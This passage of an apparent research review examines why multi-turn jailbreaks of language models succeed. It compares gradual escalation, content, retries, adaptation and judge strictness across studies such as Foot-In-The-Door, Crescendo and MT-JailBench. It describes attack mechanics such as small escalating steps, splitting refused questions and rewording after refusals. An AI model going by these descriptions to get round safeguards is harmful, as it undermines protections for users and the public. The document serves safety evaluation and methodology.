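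If boundary erosion depends only on how many times the model has agreed, shuffling or reversing the steps should make no difference, while merging them should lower the success rate because it leaves fewer agreements. If each agreement has to prepare the model for a slightly larger one, as in the foot-in-the-door technique, the order matters too. Reversing the steps should then lower the success rate the most, because the conversation jumps from the mildest request straight to the forbidden one.

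| Change to the earlier turns | Erosion, if the number of agreements counts | Erosion, if each agreement prepares the next | Content, or path with saved replies | Path with fresh replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | Same | Lower | Same | Lower |
| Reversed | Same | Lowest | Same | Lower |
| Merged | Lower | Lower | Same | Lower |

A fall in success after reversing the saved turns would not prove erosion, though, because reversing also puts the mildest turn just before the last message. When Bullwinkel and colleagues restored turns one by one, the turn in that position usually changed the probe reading most. The experimenter could keep the original turn there and shuffle only the earlier ones. Four earlier turns have only 24 possible orders, so the experimenter could run them all and check whether success is higher for orders closer to the original.

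Li and colleagues come closest to this, with a condition that asks questions of mixed severity in random order. They conclude from their controls as a whole that success depends more on how deliberately the attacker organizes the requests than on matched increases in length or number of queries. This is evidence against the idea that any long conversation will work. But a random order can start with a severe question, which a model will often refuse, leaving less for the next question to build on. A lower success rate in that condition would therefore fit both the path explanation and erosion.

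Successful attacks tend to escalate. *Not All Turns Matter* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used a classifier to label each of the attacker's messages as safe, controversial or unsafe. In successful attacks on Qwen2.5 7B, it labelled 14% of first messages and 80% of fifth messages unsafe. Failed attacks often became explicit too early or stayed mild for too long.

That pattern arises partly because the software stopped each attack at the first reply that counted as a success. A conversation reached a fifth turn only if the earlier turns had failed, so the five-turn successes exclude explicit openings that worked immediately. The pattern also varies by model. On gpt-oss-20b, only 46% of the fifth messages in successful attacks were unsafe, and 20% were still safe.

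### Reordering examples that don't escalate

The clearest reordering test used many-shot jailbreaking, which fills one prompt with examples of compliance. In tests on Llama 3.1 8B and GLM-4 9B, Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2025), in *PANDAS*, took 30 such prompts that had worked, randomly shuffled the examples and sent the prompts again. An attempt counted as a success only if a judge model rated the reply unsafe and the reply contained no phrases from a list of typical refusals.

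Most of the prompts still worked, and those that had originally failed both checks kept failing. Ma and colleagues call the experiment preliminary and give no exact count.

This suggests that the choice of examples and the final request matter more than the order of the examples, at least in many-shot jailbreaking on two small models. The result is only weak evidence about gradual escalation, because the examples don't build on each other. In the novel example, each one would show an assistant giving away the ending of a different book, so their order would hardly matter, whereas the question about the elder sister's secret makes little sense until someone has mentioned a sister.

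Ma and colleagues had also drawn the examples at random, so shuffling them only replaced one arbitrary order with another. The experiment therefore never compared a rising order with any other. Sorting the same examples by severity and comparing rising, falling and random orders would be a small change that made the experiment much more informative. It would show whether a model responds to a rising pattern, though it would still leave out real turns, since everything arrives in one prompt.

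*Be a Multitude to Itself* (2025) tested reordering on an even smaller scale, within single attack prompts. The researchers shuffled a prompt's words and had the attacking model reorganize them. The success rate was 77.5%, compared with 80% for the original prompts. But the attacking model could restore a sensible order as it rewrote, so the result mainly shows that the attack didn't need its exact wording.

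### Leaving out one turn

An experimenter can also measure how much each turn contributes by leaving it out. He and colleagues did this with saved conversations. They removed one earlier exchange, both the user's message and the reply, kept the final request and all the other exchanges, and generated a new final reply. The contribution of turn t is then

cₜ = p(all turns) − p(all turns except t)

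where p is the chance that the final request succeeds. He and colleagues used a simpler yes-or-no version for their main count. If removing a turn made a successful conversation fail, they called the turn attack-critical, and otherwise redundant.

In successful conversations, 47.1% of the earlier turns were critical and 52.9% were redundant. In failed conversations, removing a turn made no difference 94.1% of the time. In the other 5.9% of cases, the attack succeeded without the turn. Some of those turns may have contained a refusal or warning, which would fit the evidence from *Jigsaw Puzzles* that an earlier refusal makes another more likely.

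Even if half the turns in a conversation look redundant, an attacker may not be able to delete them all. He et al. warn that turns interact strongly and that their method only approximates each turn's contribution. Suppose two replies both mention the lighthouse, and the final question works 80% of the time if at least one of them is present but 10% of the time if neither is. Removing either reply alone changes nothing, so both look redundant, but removing both lowers the success rate by 70 percentage points.

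The opposite can happen too. If the question works 80% of the time with both replies but 10% of the time with only one or neither, removing either reply lowers the success rate by 70 points. The two contributions then add up to 140 points, twice what the pair actually adds. The Shapley value, a fairer method, averages a turn's contribution over every order in which the turns could have been added. It gives each reply 35 points in both cases, but the number of combinations to test doubles with every extra turn.

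He and colleagues also warn that a conversation with an exchange removed may be unlike anything the model normally reads. They replaced the missing exchange with a short note saying that a round of dialogue had been omitted. A model might react to that note, or to the break in the conversation, regardless of what the missing exchange contained.

Any edit can also make a borderline success fail. The judge scored replies from 0 to 1, and the default threshold for success was 0.9, so a drop from 0.91 to 0.89 would be enough for a turn to count as critical. Suppose an irrelevant edit makes 20% of successful conversations fail. If c is the share of turns that are truly necessary, the measured share is c + 0.2(1 − c), so a measured 47.1% corresponds to a true share of about 34%. One could measure this error by rewording turns without changing their meaning.

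If each agreement made the model a little readier for the next, we'd expect most turns to contribute something. The finding that half are redundant doesn't rule this out, because a yes-or-no count misses small contributions, and the other agreements stay in the transcript when one turn is removed. The critical turns don't show that agreeing matters either, because removing an exchange also removes its facts. Replacing the exchange with an unrelated one of the same length would help separate the effect of agreeing from the effect of the facts, because the model would still agree to something but the original content would be gone.

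Wei and colleagues deleted runs of early messages and found much the same redundancy in failed attacks as in successful ones. For the failed attacks, they measured how many messages it took to get back to the best point the attack had reached. Failed attacks that came close to success needed about 1.5 messages if that point came in the second turn and 2.7 if it came in the fifth. Longer conversations therefore needed more history, but the number of messages needed grew more slowly than the number used.

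### More steps, more text and more tries

Adding steps raises the success rate up to a point. The attack in *Foot-In-The-Door*, by Weng and colleagues, starts from a planned series of questions that rise in severity, normally over 12 levels. When they varied the number of levels, the success rate rose to a peak at around 9 to 12, then levelled off, with some fluctuation at 15. It peaked at 9 levels for Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B, and at 12 for Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o mini.

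The earlier attack of almost the same name, which Wang and colleagues published in 2024, splits a question into smaller ones whenever the model refuses. Across 60 harmful questions and eight models, it succeeded 83.9% of the time on average, whereas asking directly worked at most 15% of the time on any model. The attack succeeded more often as Wang and colleagues raised the limit on layers of splitting from one to three. They conclude that splitting makes the model less vigilant towards each smaller question.

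Neither experiment isolates the effect of the steps, because other things grew along with them. The table compares the two experiments with many-shot jailbreaking, where Ma and colleagues varied the number of examples.

| Experiment | What increased | Total text | Attempts | Final request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weng and colleagues | Levels of severity | Increased | More questions, so more chances to repair a refusal | Same goal, but the wording could change |
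| Wang and colleagues | Layers of splitting | Increased | More questions after each refusal | Changed with each split |
| Ma and colleagues | Examples of compliance | Increased | Three throughout | Same |

The extra attempts matter most in the 2024 attack. Its software checks every reply against the original harmful question and stops at the first success. A higher limit on splitting lets it keep trying where it would otherwise have stopped. We'd therefore expect more layers to produce more successes even if splitting didn't make the model more likely to comply on any single attempt.

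Wang and colleagues, whose attack asks for parts of a story, also varied what the first split contained. They compared asking for the plot alone with adding the background, the villain or both, and adding both worked best. The comparison again varies the content as well as the number of steps, because a villain and a background give the model more to continue from.

The many-shot results show how far success can rise without any escalation. Ma and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, putting increasing numbers of examples before each request. The success rate rose from 0.6% with no examples to 3.1% with eight, 16.2% with 16, 31.9% with 32 and 45.0% with 64, then fell slightly to 41.9% with 128. The curve for levels of severity has much the same shape, a rise followed by a plateau, but here the examples were in random order and no request was a step towards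 the next.

The pattern varies by model. On GLM-4 9B, success rose from 1.4% to 34.2% with the first eight examples and then stayed between 32% and 36%. In both cases the attempts and the final request stayed the same, so the added text must have caused the rise. However, the examples contained harmful answers, while the early turns of a gradual escalation mostly don't.

*Be a Multitude to Itself* also found a peak. It turned single attack prompts into dialogues of two to five rounds, and the success rate rose to 74.58% at four rounds, then fell at five. The paper reports 80% for the original single prompts, so the gain from two rounds to four doesn't mean that an attacker needed more than one round. It counted a dialogue as successful if the model continued it without protest, which is a looser standard than requiring the model to give the forbidden answer.

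### Smaller steps after a refusal

Weng and colleagues report another experiment that comes closer to isolating step size. When a model refuses a question, their attack can insert a new one of intermediate severity, which makes the next step smaller. Alternatively, it can ask the model to revise its previous reply so that it fits the conversation better. They switched these features off in different combinations. The success rates on 100 requests from JailbreakBench, a public collection, were, in percent:

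| Model | Full attack | Intermediate questions only | Neither feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92 | 91 | 75 |
| Llama 3 8B | 98 | 63 | 59 |
| Qwen2 7B | 95 | 75 | 76 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 94 | 81 | 80 |

The difference between the last two columns is the effect of the intermediate questions on their own. They raised the success rate by 16 points on Llama 3.1 8B, four on Llama 3 8B and one on Qwen1.5 7B, while it fell by one point on Qwen2 7B. With 100 requests, chance could easily produce the three small differences. On those three models, most of the attack's advantage came from having the model revise its replies, or from combining the two features.

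Even the 16 points may overstate the effect of smaller steps. If the model also refuses the intermediate question, the software rewords it until the model accepts, so this feature adds tries as well as steps. A control would give the attack the same number of extra tries but use them to reword the original refused question without making it less severe. The absolute rates also depend on the judge.

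The revisions fit the path explanation fairly well. They change the text of the model's last reply, so the next question has more suitable material to build on. Weng and colleagues interpret them as deepening the model's "self-corruption", but a more suitable reply would help the attack even if the model's readiness to comply never changed.

### A smooth climb or a leap

Weng and colleagues also tested step size by keeping only part of a 12-level conversation. One version kept the last few levels, such as 9, 10, 11 and 12. The other kept the first few and then jumped to the last, as in 1, 2, 3 and 12. Both examples have four questions and end with the same one. The version with the late levels worked better, and Weng and colleagues conclude that a smooth increase is crucial.

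The two versions differ in content as well as step size. A question at level 11 is close to the forbidden request, so the reply to it may already contain much of the final answer, whereas the reply at level 3 probably contains little of it. On Weng and colleagues' severity scale of 1 to 5, replies averaged 2.32 at level 1 and 4.23 at level 12. A model that simply continued from the text in its context would answer the final question better if given the late levels, whatever the step size.

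The version with the late levels also has a jump, the largest in the series, because it opens at level 9 with nothing before it. If the foot-in-the-door effect requires a small first request, this version has lost that effect, yet the attack still worked. A jump at the start seems to weaken the attack less than a jump at the end. The content of the last few replies explains this more easily than a gradual loss of resistance does.

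Weng and colleagues take the rise in scores from 2.32 to 4.23 as a sign that the model's alignment weakens over the conversation. But the questions also became more harmful at each level. Even if the model's willingness to comply stayed the same, it would give more harmful answers to more harmful questions, so the scores don't show whether that willingness changed. Asking the same level-6 question after two, four and five earlier turns would be a better test.

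Another of their experiments suggests that a model needn't take the steps itself. They took the questions and replies from attacks on one model and gave them to another as its conversation history. Histories from Llama 3.1 8B succeeded on 76% of requests with Mistral 7B and 70% with GPT-4o mini, compared with 96% and 95% when the attack ran on those models directly. Since the second model hadn't agreed to any of the earlier requests, the small steps must have worked largely through the text they added to the conversation. But the history presented the replies as the second model's own, so this apparent record of compliance may still have eroded its resistance.

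### Dividing harmless tasks

Adding turns changes how well a model performs even when there is nothing to refuse. In Laban and Hayashi's harmless tasks, models averaged about 90% when they got the whole instruction at the start and 65% when they got the same information in pieces over several turns. Splitting the instruction did little harm by itself, since models did nearly as well when all the pieces were listed in a single message as when the instruction was left whole.

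They also split an instruction into anywhere from one to eight pieces, and performance dropped even with only two turns. Experiments that add steps to a jailbreak therefore need a harmless control with the same number of turns.

The drop occurred even though the divided version had an advantage. Each conversation ended as soon as the model gave a correct answer, so a model that replied after every piece could have several chances, while a model given the whole instruction had one. Extra chances usually make multi-turn jailbreaks look stronger, but here they didn't offset the harm from dividing the instruction.

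Most of that damage was to reliability, since a model's best runs got only slightly worse over turns. If jailbreak attempts also become more variable over turns, a test that counts the best of three tries, as Ma and colleagues' did, could show a gain from extra steps even when the average attempt is no more successful.

The harmless tasks always state the overall goal in the first piece and add details later, whereas in a gradual escalation the goal comes last. In the novel example, the user would ask how the book ends and only then explain which book it is. That order invites the early guesses that did much of the damage.

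Laban and Hayashi also found that models do better when each turn is a separate small task than when they have to combine information from several turns. The questions in a gradual escalation are closer to separate tasks, so dividing a request this way would probably harm the answers less than the 25-point drop suggests.

### How to isolate step size

The number and size of the steps are hard to separate because each limits the other. If a conversation starts at one level of severity and ends at another, with n steps of sizes d₁ to dₙ between them, then

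d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ = D

where D is the total distance from start to end. The average step is D/n, so adding steps necessarily makes them smaller on average. An experimenter can, however, keep the number of steps fixed and make one of them much larger than the rest.

The difficulty is to do this without changing the content, as happened with levels 1, 2, 3 and 12. One solution is to keep all the text in the same order and move only the boundaries between turns. Suppose the user asks six questions before the one about the last chapter: three about the harbour town, then one each about the lighthouse, the sisters and the elder sister's secret. The experimenter saves the answer to each and arranges the same material in two ways:

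| Turn | Small steps | One large step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All three questions about the town | First question about the town |
| 2 | The lighthouse | Second question about the town |
| 3 | The sisters | Third question about the town |
| 4 | The elder sister's secret | The lighthouse, the sisters and the secret |
| 5 | The last chapter | The last chapter |

Both versions have five turns, with the same questions and saved answers in the same order and the same final request. In the second version, the conversation stays in the harbour town for three turns, and then nearly all the remaining increase in severity comes in one step. The content explanation predicts equal success, and so does the path explanation, because the replies already exist. If a series of small agreements makes the model more willing to comply, the first version should succeed more often.

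The experimenter could instead vary the number of steps by dividing the same six questions and answers into one, two, three or six turns before the final request. A harmless final question, such as one about the colour of the lighthouse, would show whether the model follows the conversation equally well in each version.

The experimenter should then run both five-turn versions live, sending the same user messages but letting the model write fresh replies. If large steps matter because they produce refusals or less useful replies, the gap between the versions should be larger in the live runs. The part of the effect that works through the replies is roughly

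(small steps, live − one large step, live) − (small steps, saved − one large step, saved)

with each term standing for a success rate. The live runs would need the same number of attempts in both versions, no rewording after refusals, and a judge who sees only the last reply. *MT-JailBench* provides part of what this requires, because it can fix the number of turns, the retries and the judging while changing one component of an attack.

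Researchers also need a way to measure the size of each step. In *Foot-In-The-Door*, a language model writes the series of questions, so level 6 is not necessarily halfway to level 12. Different measures can also disagree. In successful attacks, He and colleagues found that messages became more harmful over the conversation according to their classifier, but their similarity in meaning to the forbidden request showed no strong upward trend. A reasonable starting point would be to have people rate each question without knowing which version it came from.

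The experiment would also need more runs than most published ablations use. If the success rate is around 50% and the runs are independent, it takes about 390 runs of each version to detect a true difference of 10 percentage points 80% of the time. With 100 runs of each, chance alone would often produce a gap of seven points or more.

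## How much of the multi-turn advantage comes from adapting and retrying?

Retrying alone can explain much of the gap between single-turn and multi-turn success rates in live attacks, though probably not all of it. In a live conversation, the attacker can read each reply before writing the next message and try again after a refusal, which an attacker who sends only one message can't do. A higher success rate over several turns therefore doesn't show that gradual escalation helped.

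Suppose a user asks the assistant how the novel ends, gets a refusal, and keeps rewording the question until the fourth wording works. The conversation has four turns but no escalation, since the first three turns are failed attempts at the same request.

### Five turns or five tries

*AutoAdv* (Reddy, Zagula and Saban, 2025) reports a multi-turn gain that fits this description. An attacking model disguised harmful requests from AdvBench and sent them to Llama 3.1 8B. The success rate was 35% with a limit of one turn and 86% with a limit of five.

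The attack sent another message only if the previous one had failed, so the 86% is the share of requests that worked within five tries. If each try had an independent 35% chance of working, the best-of-k formula would give 1 − 0.65⁵ = 88%, slightly more than the attack achieved.

Reddy and colleagues instead attribute the gain to the attacker steering the conversation gradually towards harmful topics, and write that long exchanges appear to erode the model's defences. But boundary erosion requires the model to agree to a series of smaller requests, and it never did. The first message already contained the whole request in disguise, and every later message followed a failure.

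Later turns don't have to be more effective than the first to produce these numbers, either. If the two limits are comparable, the four extra turns succeeded on 51 of the 65 percentage points that failed at first, which would take an average success rate of 32% per extra turn. Erosion is still possible, because the easiest requests succeed early and drop out, so a steady success rate on the harder ones that remain could hide it.

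### Why five tries usually fall short of the formula

The 88% figure is too high because requests differ in difficulty, so extra tries add less. If half the requests worked 60% of the time and the other half 10%, the first try would still succeed 35% of the time on average, but at least one of five tries would succeed only 70% of the time.

Repeated runs of fixed conversations show how inaccurate the formula can be. In *MultiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran saved series of user messages up to ten times each, without changing the wording or reacting to the replies. The table compares their results for two collections of multi-turn jailbreaks, judged by GPT-4o mini, with the result expected if five tries were independent.

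| Collection and model | First try | Within five tries | Five independent tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDialBench on Llama 3.1 8B | 40.5% | 63.4% | 93% |
| RedQueen on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 38.3% | 78.1% | 91% |

Plain repetition added 23 points in one case and 40 in the other, so a large gain is possible without adaptation. But both results are well below what independent tries would give, and below the 86% that Reddy and colleagues report from a lower starting point. Something other than repetition may therefore have contributed to their result.

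New wording is the most obvious possible explanation for the multi-turn advantage. A request that always fails in one wording may work in another, so five different messages should succeed more often than five copies of the same one. The attacker might also learn something useful from the replies, or the earlier turns might make the model more compliant.

Separating these possibilities takes two conditions that Reddy and colleagues don't report, the middle two in this table:

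| Condition | What it adds to the condition above |
|---|---|
| One message | (starting point) |
| Up to five messages, each in a new conversation, with the replies hidden from the attacker | More tries and new wording |
| Up to five messages, each in a new conversation, with the replies shown to the attacker | Adaptation |
| Up to five turns in one conversation | The model can read the earlier turns |

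Only the last step concerns the conversation itself. It could even lower the success rate, because the transcript fills with refusals, and the edited conversations in *Jigsaw Puzzles* suggest that one refusal makes another more likely. If it raised the success rate, it would still take a content-matched comparison to tell whether the text or the turn structure was responsible.

### Different prompts for the same aims

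A fixed script run once avoids the problem because the attacker can't retry or react. *MultiBreak* is a collection of 10,389 such scripts, each with two to six user messages, covering 2,665 harmful aims. Song and colleagues found that the scripts succeeded more often than single messages written for the same aims, and that the gap grew with the number of turns. They conclude that multi-turn conversations expose weaknesses that single messages do not.

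However, the two sides of this comparison came from different attacks. The single messages came from ADV-LLM, whose success rate varies widely between models. *SEMA* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that it succeeded on 63.7% of AdvBench requests with Llama 3.1 8B but on only 6.7% with GPT-4.1 mini. Beating ADV-LLM on a model like GPT-4.1 mini is therefore weak evidence about single messages in general.

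Selection also favoured the scripts. A new script entered the collection only if it had worked in at least three quarters of the model-judge combinations used to build it, and Song and colleagues describe no such filter for the single messages. The largest advantage they report, 44.8 points for six-turn scripts, comes from the five categories of harm in which single messages had done worst. Single messages probably did badly in some of those categories by chance, which would exaggerate the gap.

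The advantage was much smaller when they took 50 new aims from another dataset and had their models write new scripts for them. The success rates on a first try, in percent, were:

| Model | Original single request | Script of 2–6 turns | Script of 7–10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 14.0 | 16.8 | 17.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.0 | 14.8 | 16.8 |

The scripts did better on all three models, but by a modest 3 to 13 points. An 8% success rate on 50 requests means four successes, which is compatible with a true rate from 2% to 19%. The single requests were also the originals from the dataset, whereas models trained to get past refusals wrote the scripts, so the gap mixes the effect of turns with the effect of better wording. Longer scripts did slightly better than shorter ones on two models and worse on the third.

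### Equal budgets

Live attacks also differ in how many tries they get. *MT-JailBench* ran five multi-turn attacks on the same 159 harmful requests, each under two budgets. The larger budget followed the attack's original settings and allowed up to 50 exchanges with the target model. The smaller one allowed ten exchanges and no restart after a failed conversation. Both budgets limited each conversation to five turns.

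They also scored the generous-budget and limited-budget runs under a stricter rule, which counted a success only if three different judges agreed. The success rates on GPT-4o, in percent, were:

| Attack | Generous budget, own judge | Limited budget, own judge | Generous budget, all judges | Limited budget, all judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 74.2 | 79.3 | 64.8 | 67.3 |
| Chain of Attack | 92.5 | 80.5 | 49.1 | 44.7 |
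| ActorBreaker | 64.8 | 30.8 | 43.4 | 19.5 |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 86.8 | 79.3 | 17.6 | 17.6 |
| X-Teaming | 87.9 | 71.7 | 72.6 | 59.8 |

ActorBreaker's success rate fell from 64.8% to 30.8% when the budget shrank. The larger budget let it start over with up to five different plans. Five independent starts, each with a 30.8% chance of success, would produce at least one success 84% of the time, so the extra starts are more than enough to explain the higher rate.

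Crescendo's rate stayed about level. With the smaller budget, it rose by 5.0 points on GPT-4o, but with 159 requests a difference of that size could easily be chance. It changed by less than four points on each of GPT-5 and two sizes of Llama 3.

The comparison shows only that allowing more than ten exchanges added little. Crescendo may still depend on retries, because a ten-exchange budget leaves room for five of them in a five-turn conversation, and Russinovich and colleagues found that some tasks became hard when they switched retractions off.

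On GPT-5, the budget mattered more for some attacks. Chain of Attack's success rate fell from 81.1% to 45.9% by its own judge, and X-Teaming's from 56.6% to 31.8%. With the limited budget and all three judges, Crescendo reached 18.3% and X-Teaming 25.2%, while the other three attacks scored between 7.6% and 11.3%.

### What the judge accepts

Changing the judge causes a larger drop in the table than changing the budget. Foot-In-The-Door, Weng and colleagues' attack based on boundary erosion, succeeded on 86.8% of requests according to its own judge but on 17.6% when all three judges had to agree. The pattern was similar on the other three models. High success rates for this attack are therefore weak evidence that small agreements lead a model to give seriously harmful answers.

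Requiring judges to agree undercounts real successes. If three judges each detect 90% of them and err independently, all three will agree on only 73%. But Crescendo lost just 9.4 points on GPT-4o under the same rule, so undercounting could explain Foot-In-The-Door's 69-point loss only if it were far worse for that attack's replies. Chain of Attack's judge accepted fewer than half as many Foot-In-The-Door successes as Foot-In-The-Door's own judge did. The researchers suggest that judges designed for one attack may overfit to it.

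A lenient judge can also make an attack less effective. If the software stops as soon as its own judge reports a success, the conversation may end before the model has written anything that a stricter judge would count as a success.

False positives inflate the measured success rate more when the attacker can retry. Suppose a judge wrongly counts 5% of failed replies as successes, independently each time. If no attempt ever works, 5% of requests will still be counted as successes after one try, 40% after ten, and 92% after 50. A multi-turn attack that checks every reply and stops at the first apparent success could therefore show a large advantage over a single message even if neither ever worked.

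Conversations can also drift away from the original request. Feng and colleagues tested ActorBreaker, which they call ActorAttack, on gpt-oss-20b using AdvBench. Its success rate was 88.3% when any reply without a typical refusal phrase counted as a success, but 6.5% when a judge model checked whether the reply satisfied the original request. They attribute the difference to conversations that ended with a harmless question. In the novel example, the user might finish by asking about the history of lighthouses, and the assistant would answer. A single message that states the request has less room to drift, so checking only for refusals favours conversations.

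Even judges that check for harmful content can give very different results. Song and colleagues ran the CoSafe conversations on GPT-5 and got a success rate of 0.6% with Llama Guard as the judge and 51.9% with GPT-4o mini. In a check against human labels on a small DeepSeek model, Llama Guard marked 60% of the harmless replies as harmful. The GPT judge marked none of them as harmful, but it missed so many harmful replies that its labels matched the human ones on only 13.4% of all replies.

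The single-turn and multi-turn attack success rates in a system card, the safety report a developer publishes with a new model, are comparable only if they cover the same requests and use the same judge and number of tries. The multi-turn rate also depends on which attack the developer uses. In *MT-JailBench*, Crescendo succeeded on 30.8% of requests with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while X-Teaming succeeded on 3.1% with the same budget and judge.

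### Reacting to replies

Comparing attacks under equal budgets and judges still doesn't show whether an attacker gains anything by reading the replies. The closest evidence in *MT-JailBench* is a test on GPT-4o that replaced Crescendo's components, one at a time, with their equivalents from other attacks. Replacing the component that writes the messages lowered the success rate substantially. Changing how the attack reworded failed messages or decided when to retry usually made less difference.

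Crescendo and X-Teaming write each message after reading the conversation so far, while the other three attacks plan their messages in advance and revise them only when something goes wrong. The researchers suggest that Crescendo and X-Teaming may have done better because they use the replies.

That may be right, but the components also differ in their instructions and in the kind of conversation they produce. A direct test would use the same message writer twice, once with access to the replies and once without. The smaller effect of the retry components doesn't show that retrying is unimportant, because every version of the attack could retry and the test only compared ways of doing so.

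*MT-JailBench* also lacks a content-matched single-message condition. Crescendo's 67.3% success rate on GPT-4o is more trustworthy than most such figures because it was measured with a limited budget and three judges. But we don't know how many of those conversations would also have worked as flattened transcripts, so we can't use the figure to estimate the size of the structure effect.

### Turns written in advance

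An attack can do well without reacting to the target's replies. In *SEMA*, an attacking model writes every user message before the conversation begins. With one try per request, Feng and colleagues report average success rates of 80.1% on AdvBench and 75.0% on HarmBench across Qwen2.5 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 mini.

So live adaptation isn't necessary for a high multi-turn success rate, at least on these models. This narrows the path explanation, because a script written in advance can't build on details the model happens to mention, such as the lighthouse. But the model's replies are still in the transcript when the last message arrives, so they may help the attack even if the attacker never reads them.

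The attack depends on feedback from earlier conversations. Its attacking model learned from practice runs against Llama 3.1 8B, and the reported settings imply roughly 35,000 of them. This adapting and retrying happened before the test, so the success rate for one try doesn't count it. The practice requests were also 80% of AdvBench, although the result on HarmBench suggests familiarity with the requests wasn't the main reason for the high rate.

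In the same experiment, Feng and colleagues ran Crescendo and the other interactive attacks against one model, saved the user messages, and replayed them to the models under test. The replayed messages couldn't respond to the new replies, so the experiment can't measure how much adapting helps. Crescendo's average of only 39.9% on AdvBench therefore doesn't show that planning beats adapting.

The number of tries also mattered here. On HarmBench with GPT-4.1 mini, the single-message attack Jailbreak-R1 succeeded on 15.1% of requests with one try and on 93.5% within 50. *SEMA*, a multi-turn attack, succeeded on 79.8% with one try and 96.8% within five. The multi-turn attack leads by about 65 points when each gets one try, but the single-message attack leads if it gets 50 tries and the multi-turn attack gets only one.

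Neither retries during the test nor live adaptation contributed to that 65-point gap, but the two attacks used completely different text. Feng and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of turns by training versions of their own attack limited to one, three, five, seven and ten turns. Success against Qwen2.5 3B rose as the limit increased to seven, then fell at ten. The amount of text followed the same pattern, and they acknowledge that total length may have contributed.

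These scripts would suit a compression experiment unusually well. Their messages don't refer to details that only one model's replies contained, so more of the text would still make sense when combined into a single message. An experimenter could compare each script with its compressed version and its flattened transcript, allowing the same number of tries for all three, which would keep adaptation and retries out of the comparison.
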